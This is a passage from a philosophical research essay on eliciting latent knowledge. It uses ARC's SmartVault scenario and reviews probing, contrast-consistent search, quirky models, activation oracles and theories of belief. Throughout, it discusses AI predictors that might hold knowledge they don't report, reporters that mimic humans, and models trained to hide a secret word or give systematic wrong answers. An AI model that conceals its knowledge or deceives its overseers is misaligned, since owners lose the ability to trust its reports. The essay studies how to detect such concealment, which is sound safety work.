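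Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents that act on their environment. Here the environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. It can get from any state to any other, and its rules don't change over time. The agent receives goals made up of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any state *s*, action *a* and next state *s′*, let *P* be the probability that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s′*. Then one can compute from the agent's choices an estimate of *P* that is off by at most

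√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.9, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045.

The proof by Richens and colleagues uses either-or goals. Suppose bolting the door catches a thief 90 percent of the time. With its first move, the agent must commit to getting either at most *r* catches in 100 attempts or more than *r*. When *r* is small, a capable agent picks "more than *r*". It switches when *r* reaches about 90, so an observer can estimate the probability from the switching point. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not have learned any such model.

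They write that the theorem shows the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. In their conclusion they go one step further and infer that the agent's activations (the internal values a network computes on a given input) must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations.

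To choose well when *r* is 50, the agent only has to determine that catches will be more frequent than that. The figure of 0.9 comes from asking the question many times with different values of *r*. The network as a whole must contain enough information to answer all of these questions, but the activations on any one run need not contain the figure. This matters for ELK because a reporter attached to the SmartVault's predictor reads the activations for one plan.

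### When the fact is hidden

The vault's predictor already models what the camera will show, so the owner learns nothing new from a theorem that recovers how visible states follow one another. The camera might not show the diamond's real location. Richens and colleagues say that it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the result still holds when the agent sees only imperfect observations and chooses partly at random. Its relevance to ELK is limited because the proof defines goals in terms of the real states, including ones that the agent can't see. The agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, and the best policy for the goals in the proof is to move mostly at random after the first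 step. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, as in the extreme case where every state looks the same.

The SmartVault's predictor belongs to this second case because its training score depends on how well it forecasts video. To use the first version of the theorem, the developers would have to score the system on where the diamond really is. If they could do that for complicated plans, they wouldn't need a reporter.

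*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to a theorem about the vault. Nayebi considers agents that bet on future observations, such as whether the camera will show a diamond after a given series of actions. Different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour, so good betting doesn't reveal which one is at work, but it does constrain the agent's memory. If two histories call for confident bets in opposite directions, an agent whose memory treats them as the same must do badly on at least one.

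Suppose the vault's camera shows the same picture just after action *a* as just after action *b*, but the later chance of a diamond is 0.911 after *a* and 0.279 after *b*. An agent that remembers the two histories as the same and always bets on a diamond does as well as possible after *a*. After *b* it wins 27.9 percent of the time, when it could have won 72.1 percent. The fraction of achievable success it loses, averaged over the two histories, is about 31 percent, and no other strategy that treats them alike does better. An agent with a smaller average loss must therefore remember the two histories differently.

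I think this part of the second premise survives. A good predictor has to register differences that matter to its forecasts. But the two-entry table also does that, because it has separate entries for *a* and *b*. Nayebi's theorem requires a distinction between the histories, which need not be a distinction between tampering and no tampering. If a fake diamond would look just like the real one under every test in training, the theorem doesn't require even that distinction. As Nayebi puts it, no such theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that the goals never test.

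### A transformer that predicts orbits

Theorems give conditions under which a predictor must have learned the hidden structure. Whether real networks learn it when those conditions don't hold is an empirical question, and the best-known recent test uses planets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. They used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems with masses and orbits like those of known planets around other stars, and turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observations. The model was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and was trained on about 20 billion tokens (the units a transformer reads and predicts). It predicted orbits accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen.

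Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had also learned about gravity by training it a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet. A model that had organized its predictions around Newton's laws should learn this easily and extend it to new cases. This model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit its predictions, they found a nonsensical law that changed depending on which slice of the data they used.

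The general version of their test, the inductive bias probe, trains a model on many small made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. The model should treat two inputs alike on the new tasks if they correspond to the same state, and should usually be able to tell them apart if they don't. On Othello, the models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, not by the full state of the board. Earlier researchers had found a representation of the board inside an Othello-playing network, and could change the network's predicted moves by altering that representation. The two findings are compatible, since a network can contain a representation that it doesn't rely on when it learns something new.

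For the same reason, the orbit result doesn't prove that the force is absent from the transformer's activations. The probe measures how a model generalizes after more training, and Vafa and colleagues chose it partly because a decoder can find several different states in the activations without showing which one the model uses. The result does show that accurate forecasts are poor evidence that a model has learned the particular hidden quantity a person would use to explain them. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from ellipses without a theory of force. But fitting an ellipse requires working out its size, shape and orientation, which aren't visible in any single position. So even a purely Keplerian predictor needs some hidden quantities, though they may not be the ones the owner will ask about.

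The main reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the failure to the way the model was set up. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the released model had only partly learned the tokens' spatial arrangement. The best linear readout of the coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A model that can't reliably recover distances can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

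More data only partly helps with this. In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the data cut the shortfall from a perfect readout by a factor of about 2.2, while doubling the number of tokens raised it by a factor of about 2.5. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem. Small errors then build up over a long forecast, so Liu and colleagues added noise to the training sequences to counter them. With these two changes, the transformer learned to fit ellipses.

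Liu and colleagues needed a third change to get from Kepler to Newton, so they gave the model only the most recent positions. Over a short enough interval, a planet's next position depends on its current and previous ones, so a model with a short window can't fit a curve to the whole orbit and has to rely on something like the local force. They report that models with a short window developed internal representations of Newtonian force, while models with a long one stayed Keplerian.

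If they are right, a network can come to represent the hidden quantity when it has no other good way to make its forecasts, and developers can influence whether it does. That's encouraging for anyone who gets to design the predictor, but less so for the SmartVault as ARC describes it, where the predictor receives all the footage so far and so resembles the models with a long window. The analogy between planets and burglaries is loose, and I wouldn't put much weight on it. But ARC wants a method that works however the predictor turns out, and the long-window transformers predict accurately without representing the hidden quantity.

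## How to tell the predictor's beliefs from its other internal states

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor keeps track of the diamond, so that some internal state changes whenever the diamond changes hands. The second assumption is that this state is the predictor's own belief. According to representationalism, a belief must have the right content and the right role in thought and action. A predictor may have many states with content about the diamond, and most of them may have some other role.

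### Whose view of the diamond?

To forecast the footage, the predictor has to forecast what people will do, and people act on what they believe. A thief will search until he thinks he has the diamond and then leave, and a guard who thinks it is gone will raise the alarm. So a good predictor may have separate states for where the diamond is, where the thief thinks it is, and where the guard thinks it is. It may also have a state for what the owner will conclude from the video, if the owner's reaction affects later footage.

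The table shows how a reporter would answer "Does the thief have the diamond?" if it read each of these states.

| Scenario | Predictor's own view | Thief's view | Guard's view | Owner's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | No | No | No | No |
| The thief grabs the diamond in front of everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief secretly swaps the diamond for a fake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
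| The thief openly grabs a fake that the guard had put out | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The easy scenarios that people can label are like the top two rows, where all the columns agree, so a reporter could learn to read any column. Developers could stage the other two scenarios with trusted actors. Labels from the secret swap would penalize a reporter that reads the guard's or the owner's view, and labels from the decoy would penalize one that reads the thief's. But to rule out a person's column, developers need a scenario in which that person is wrong and the developers know the truth.

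Unlike the human simulator, the reporters in the table read the predictor's variables, but they may read the ones about somebody else's beliefs. A reporter that read the owner's column would give the same answers as a human simulator. Penalizing slow reporters wouldn't help against it, because the predictor has already done the inference.

Staging scenarios doesn't help distinguish the predictor's beliefs from its model of an observer who is hardly ever wrong. The predictor might model what another advanced AI would conclude from the same sensors, perhaps because some plans involve one. That conclusion could match the predictor's own view in every scenario that people can label, and differ only in the complicated ones where the owner wants a reporter.

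The predictor's belief might also be spread over several parts of the network. Suppose one part tracks the doors, another the lighting and another the people, and each computes its own probability that the diamond has gone. In easy scenarios the three agree, so a reporter scores perfectly whether it reads only one part, averages all three or takes a majority vote. If the parts later give 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is about 0.57, so the averaging reporter answers "gone", while the majority vote gives "still there". The predictor's answer depends on how the rest of the network combines the parts, which can't be determined from the easy scenarios.

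### Beliefs that nothing in the network records

Some beliefs may not correspond to any distinct internal state. In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who criticized a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program had many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early", and the tendency came from how its parts worked together.

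The vault's predictor could have beliefs like this. If it forecasts that thieves will come through the loading bay whenever a building has one, someone studying its forecasts might say it believes the loading bay is the weak point of any such building. But there might be no group of internal values with that content for a reporter to find.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, which usually lie inactive. He suggests that a neural network's activations would encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights (the numbers that training sets) would encode its dispositional ones. A general opinion about loading bays would be dispositional, and a reporter that reads the computation for one plan might miss it. This is a limited problem for narrow ELK, because the owner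 mostly wants to know where the diamond will be if the vault carries out a particular plan, and the predictor might well compute that when it forecasts the plan's outcome.

But the predictor might not explicitly represent even the answer to that question. Suppose it has a state for every object in the room, and none of those objects is a diamond. It may have no further state for "the diamond has gone", so the reporter would have to infer this from the lack of a state for the diamond. ARC's direct translator already makes similar inferences when it turns coordinates into human categories.

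A reporter that is allowed to draw inferences might infer too much. Someone who reads that a character boarded a night train in Vienna and got off in Venice can infer that she crossed the Alps. A student who skipped the middle of the book can also guess what happened there from how such stories usually go, and will often be right. Similarly, a reporter might decode only the thief's position and the state of the lock, which are easy to find, and guess the rest from how burglaries usually go. It would do well on ordinary burglaries but fail on a plan whose trick lies in the part it didn't decode. It would be partly a translator and partly a simulator, and nobody has a general rule for how much of each is acceptable.

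Chalmers points out that if a system believes *p*, it arguably also has the inferred belief "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so no method could list all its beliefs. ELK doesn't need such a list, because the reporter only has to answer the questions that people ask. But ELK still has to distinguish what the predictor believes from what the reporter has worked out using the predictor's data.

### Accuracy

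*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a large language model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The conditions apply to internal states because the model's behaviour is a poor guide to its beliefs. Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting the person choose which event would win them a dollar, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. The vault's predictor provides even less behavioural evidence, since it only outputs video.

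A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly count usefulness to the people interpreting the system as a consideration.

Accuracy requires the answers decoded from the state to be mostly true on questions where one would expect the system to be right. They include this condition because true beliefs should help explain why the system succeeds. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but that is much harder to test. They compare the condition to how a traveller would start to interpret an unknown language, by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things such as whether it is raining.

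In the vault, the obvious questions are the ones about easy scenarios, and every column in the table passes that test. A decoder that has passed only this test can still fail badly, as an earlier experiment by the same two philosophers shows. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell that uses a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. They fed true and false statements to LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and trained probes to predict from its activations which statements were true.

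Probes that used the model's last layer and were trained on statements about other subjects correctly classified 82.6 percent of statements about science. The researchers then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8 percent, worse than guessing. They also trained probes on all the original statements, including the science ones, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes correctly classified only 52.6 percent of the negated science statements, and the best result from the three layers tested was 60.1 percent.

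The probes had presumably learned a property that correlates with truth only in plain affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit such data equally well, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by person X". More varied data can exclude some of these, but people must be able to label the training statements with confidence, which limits that variety. A vault probe might similarly learn "the diamond has gone and this is visible on camera". The thief's column is an example of "believed by person X".

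They assumed for the sake of the test that the model had beliefs, but they graded the probes against facts about the world. This matters because a probe can be right where the model is wrong. In their analogy, someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always mistaken and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what he believes. Suppose the vault's predictor always confuses the thief's two bags. A probe trained on the diamond's true location will learn to correct for this. Its answers about the bags would be useful to the owner, but they would all misreport the predictor's belief.

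### Coherence, and the search for knowledge without labels

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If the decoded probability that the diamond is on the pedestal is 0.9, the probability that it isn't should be 0.1. Rewording the question shouldn't change the answer, and the decoder should also work for combinations such as "the diamond is on the pedestal and the door is locked". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system can't be confident both that it is and that it isn't.

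This is attractive for ELK, because the owner needs answers that nobody can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based a whole method on it, contrast-consistent search. They took "knowledge" to be whatever in the activations behaves the way truth must, on the grounds that few other features would. The method has four steps:

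1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, one with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true, without any labels.

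If the probe gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the loss for that question is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and with 1 and 0 it is zero.

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the questions, their probes, trained without labels, averaged 71.2 percent correct. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels got 83.7 percent. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were not misled, but the accuracy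 of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8. That is good evidence that some information about the right answer remains in the activations when the output is wrong. Both tests scored answers by whether they were right, although the stated aim was to find the model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge".

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question's position in the list is even, a probe can output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the feature and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero.

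They also proved that any probe can be altered to give any desired answers without changing its loss, under a slightly corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. The alteration replaces *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻ for each question where the desired answer differs from the probe's.

These results establish that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A simple probe may have no way to compute whether a question's position is even. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and with 50 random starting points for each method:

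- They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. The simpler ones, which look only for the most prominent difference in the activations, detected the added word instead, and many of the contrast-consistent probes detected it perfectly.
- They inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.
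- They gave the model worked examples in which Alice answers correctly about every topic except companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, though the other unsupervised methods stayed accurate.

The experiment with companies is the closest to the vault, because the text doesn't state Alice's opinion on the case in question. The model would have had to work it out, as the predictor might work out what a thief will conclude. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

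Their more general argument doesn't depend on these details. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps to predict internet text, and these beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge is, so adding consistency requirements would not exclude them. Collin Burns had suggested elsewhere that there might be only a few features this consistent, so that people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a language model can represent a great many features and probably represents many people's beliefs. Picking out the model's own would also require some test besides consistency, since in the vault example the thief's view, the guard's view and the predictor's own are all coherent.

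Levinstein and Herrmann ran contrast-consistent search on simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. In the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated sentences 0.035, although about half of each kind were true. The probes had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the loss. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better preprocessing might remove this shortcut, but they don't expect it to solve the underlying problem, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1.

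### Uniformity, and models with two sets of answers

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across different subjects. If a decoder that works for questions about doors and lights also works for questions about diamonds, the developers can train it on questions they can answer and use it on questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is largely practical. They also report weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were phrased negatively.

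A predictor like the one in ARC's story might do badly on this condition. Nothing in its map of positions marks sentences as true or false. Decoding "the diamond has gone" would mean searching coordinates, and decoding "the lock works" might take a very different method. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that such a system has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. The direct translator doesn't need a single representation, so ELK could be solvable for a predictor that fails this condition.

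Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a related kind of generalization, from cases where a model answers correctly to cases where it doesn't. They made 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and trained eight language models separately on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 24 + 35 = 59 and accepts 24 + 35 = 69.

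In the main test, which resembled the owner's problem, the researchers trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the right answers to hard questions in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best method closed 89 percent of the gap.

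Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent when it trained on only the easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it can train on all the questions, which ought to be an advantage, but it recovered 15 percent when it did.

These results are encouraging for ELK because a probe trained on trustworthy easy cases can find the right answer inside a model that outputs mistakes. But a probe trained on Alice's contexts could learn to track either the right answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the two are the same there. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer in Bob's contexts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. They could check this because they had the answers, which the owner of the vault wouldn't have for a hard question.

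It is unclear whether the probes trained by Mallen and colleagues found what the model believed. They call the probes' outputs the model's "knowledge" and graded them against correct answers, such as sums and capitals. But when they trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and applied them in Alice's contexts, the probes didn't switch to the answers the model was now giving. That suggests that the activations carry something like Bob's answer as well as the right one, whichever name is in the prompt. The main reason to call the right answer, rather than Bob's answer, the model's knowledge is that it is right.

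Four of the sets have questions about what the character thinks, such as "Does Bob think that" a given city is the capital of its region. A model that gives Bob's mistaken opinion has answered correctly. It may only be keeping track of both the geography and Bob's opinion about it, without hiding anything. The predictor that models the thief does the same, and the experiment is evidence that a probe can separate the facts from a character's beliefs when people have reliable labels for easy cases.

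### Use

Use is the condition that best separates a belief from other states. The system must rely on the state to determine its output, in the way it would rely on a belief. In the uncle analogy, the reversed forecasts fail this condition because the uncle buys shares based on his own mistaken forecasts.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief by changing the state and observing how the model's behavior changes. Suppose a language model knows that umbrellas keep people dry and recommends one for a rainy day. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

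The same test can separate the columns of the vault table. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the thief will leave with the diamond and that the police will later open his pack. The developers change one state and run the forecast again. If the thief stays and searches the room in the new forecast, but the police still find the diamond in his pack, the developers have probably changed the predictor's model of the thief's beliefs. If he leaves as before and the police find the pack empty, the developers have probably changed the predictor's own belief about where the diamond is.

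The test works less well in the cases that worry ARC most. Since a perfect fake looks the same on camera, altering the predictor's view of where the real diamond is might not change the forecast. The developers could extend the plan so that a jeweller examines the stone afterwards, and see whether altering the state now changes the forecast. If it does, that would be evidence about the state's usual role, but it wouldn't establish that the predictor relied on the state in the original forecast.

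A more general difficulty is that a belief affects behaviour only in combination with everything else the system is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two would behave differently. They conclude that no comprehensive test for use exists yet, because nobody understands the overall algorithm of a large model well enough to say in general what role a belief should play in it.

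Some evidence suggests that an accurate decoder need not find what the system uses. Mallen and colleagues compared logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, with a simpler method that takes the difference between the average activations for true and false examples. On hard questions in Bob's contexts, the two recovered almost the same share of the gap, 68 and 69 percent, but the directions found by the simpler method had a far larger effect on the model's output.

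### Contents and attitudes

Chalmers sets a demanding standard, based on what a person would want to know about an AI system. A method should recover the system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the thief takes the diamond", and an attitude is the system's relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of what a system wants and judges, with probabilities. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

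Both parts matter for the vault. If a method detects only that the concepts "thief", "diamond" and "pack" are active, the owner can't tell whether the thief has put the diamond in the pack or taken it out. Even if the method detects the complete proposition "the thief takes the diamond", that could be the predictor's forecast, the thief's intention, or a possibility the predictor considers and rejects.

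It is especially important to distinguish supposition from belief here, because most of the plans that the predictor evaluates will never be carried out. For each plan, the predictor represents what would happen if the vault carried it out, which is harmless by itself because that is what the owner wants to know. But within a single forecast, the predictor might also consider several possibilities before it settles on the most likely one. For example, the thief might go straight to the pedestal or cut the power first. A reporter that read one of the rejected possibilities would describe a theft that the predictor doesn't expect.

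Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence for what a state represents. One is information, where the state's inputs make it correlate with the thing represented under the relevant conditions. The other is use, where the state drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone, and judges existing methods partly by which kind they rely on.

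Probing relies mostly on the information that internal states carry. People must know the truth to train a probe, which is feasible for Othello positions, where they can look at the board, but much harder in realistic cases. Separate probes for each proposition also can't reveal a proposition that nobody thought to ask about. Some recent probes build propositions out of parts. For example, they recover that Greg lives in Italy by detecting the name, the country, and a shared marker that binds the two in the activations. In the vault, such probes could distinguish a diamond in the pack from a diamond beside it.

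A sparse autoencoder, which needs no list of questions, is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of a very large stock. Chalmers discusses one built for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million possible features, of which about 100 are active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers considers this a good start on detecting concepts, but a long way from detecting propositions, let alone the system's attitude to them.

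He also answers those who doubt that machines have beliefs at all. On his view, we can speak of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal. Researchers working on ELK could adopt this idea without loss. More systems would then count as having attitudes, but the reporter would still have to distinguish the predictor's model of the vault from its model of the thief.

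### Recent experiments

Since 2025, the evidence that models encode facts they don't express has become stronger. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge as ranking: a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it scores correct answers above incorrect ones. The scores can be external, based on the probabilities of the model's outputs, or internal, based on a probe of its activations. Internal scores were better in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of fact, on average by 57 percent for Google's Gemma and 14 percent for Meta's Llama. Part of this gap arises because a model, when asked to check answers, can recognize some correct ones that it is unlikely to produce.

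This is evidence that a model's activations can contain answers that are missing from its output. But the probe's answers are still scored against the truth, so the experiment doesn't establish that the probe reads the model's opinion. The probe could be doing what the nephew does with his uncle's forecasts. *MechELK* (2026), a more recent method that uses sparse autoencoders, also measures success by how often the elicited answer matches the true one.

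Farquhar and colleagues wrote that establishing the truth about what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows, was "not currently a well-defined procedure". One way around this is to train a model to have a particular piece of knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appears neither in the training data nor in the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. Here the model "knows" the word in the sense that its hints are about it, so the answer can be checked against a fact about the model. However, the secret is simple, and the researchers know in advance that there is one.

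The closest thing to ARC's reporter is now the activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. They report that even narrowly trained oracles can generalize well to unfamiliar settings, and that more varied training improves them further. In one demonstration, an oracle given a Taboo model's activations identified both the secret word, "tree", and the goal of getting the user to guess it. This goes some way towards what Chalmers asks for, since the oracle's answers are whole propositions and can include a goal. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. As with the thief's column, the question is whether that persona reports the model's own view or plays one more character.

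According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, which makes the oracle hard to evaluate. In the vault example, the equivalent would be a reporter that recovers the video from the predictor's activations and describes what a person would see. That reporter would be a human simulator, even though its only input was the predictor's internal computation. The Taboo demonstration may not rule this out, because the hints are meant to help a reader guess the word. An oracle that reconstructed enough of the hints could infer "tree" from them, as the user would.

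## Whether the problem is well posed if beliefs are dispositions

Researchers use probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles to look for the predictor's beliefs inside the network. A dispositionalist thinks this is at best an indirect way to find them, because to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. That threatens the third assumption, that the predictor's state has its content before anybody builds a reporter. Training a reporter gives the system a new disposition to answer questions, so if beliefs are dispositions, the training might create the belief that the reporter was supposed to report.

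### Thin ice and beer

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, traces the view to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On Ryle's 1949 account, to believe that the ice is dangerously thin is to be prone to tell others so, object when somebody denies it, and draw conclusions from it. It is also to be prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters.

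Robert Stalnaker, whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, defined belief and desire together in 1984. A person believes P if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. They want P if they tend to act in ways that would bring P about if their beliefs were true. Neither definition mentions anything inside the person's head. Mia's walk to the kitchen would get her a beer if there were beer in the fridge, so it fits the belief that there is beer in the fridge and the desire for one.

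Schwitzgebel starts from the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief, which he calls its dispositional stereotype. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes offering one to a thirsty guest (behavioural), feeling surprise at an empty shelf (phenomenal, meaning that it concerns conscious experience), and concluding that there is beer in the house (cognitive). No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief. The accuracy also depends on context. A child who has memorized that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were, believes it for the purposes of a quiz on dates and perhaps not for other purposes.

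Some people only partly match the stereotype for a belief. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. Ellen, who studied Spanish, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Schwitzgebel says each woman is quite confident in some situations and quite confident of the opposite in others, rather than moderately confident throughout. He holds that once we have described all these dispositions, there is no further fact about what Geraldine or Ellen really believes.

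This is his main argument for the account, and *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) disputes it. A representationalist can reply that Geraldine has two conflicting representations, each of which guides her in some situations. That might well explain her behaviour, but it doesn't settle which of the two is her belief.

### What a predictor is disposed to do

The SmartVault's predictor can't show a belief in the ways a person might, such as by skating warily or offering someone a beer. Its only outward dispositions are to forecast a particular video when given particular footage and a particular plan. It has an enormous number of these, one for each possible input, most of which will never occur.

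Whether that is enough depends on the kind of dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes wide versions, which count dispositions to have conscious experiences, from narrow versions, which don't. Schwitzgebel's is a wide one. Galen Strawson imagines a species of "weather watchers" who have beliefs and desires about the weather but can't act on them. Schwitzgebel is happy to call them believers because they still feel surprise and draw conclusions, and he adds that without such dispositions there would be no reason to. If the predictor feels nothing, only its cognitive dispositions could support calling it a believer on his view. Narrow versions are easier to satisfy. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that "language agents", which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers. The predictor differs from these agents because it only makes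 forecasts.

Stalnaker's definition also requires a desire. The natural candidate is accuracy, in which case the predictor believes whatever would, if true, make its forecasts accurate. Suppose the predictor forecasts a diamond on the pedestal after some plan is carried out. A perfect fake would look the same on camera, so this output alone supports only the belief that the camera will show a diamond.

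The planner could be counted as part of the system, since it chooses what the vault does. If we suppose that the whole system wants good-looking footage, we can again infer from its choice of a plan with a fake diamond only that it expects the footage to look good. But we can infer more from its choices in other situations. Suppose that a jeweller is due to inspect the stone on camera, that the vault can bolt the door against him, and that the judges slightly prefer footage of an open door. The best plan then leaves the door open if the real diamond is still there, and bolts it if the stone is a fake, since the jeweller could expose the fake on camera. A system that bolts the door against jewellers only when the stone is a fake resembles Ryle's wary skater, and by Stalnaker's definition it would believe that the stone is a fake.

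Counting the planner therefore produces more recognizable evidence of belief, but it doesn't add information about the diamond, because the planner chooses only by comparing the predictor's forecasts. The predictor was already disposed to forecast an ugly scene if the jeweller came in, whether or not anything acted on that forecast.

### The argument that the problem collapses

A simple dispositionalist argument would leave ELK with nothing to elicit:

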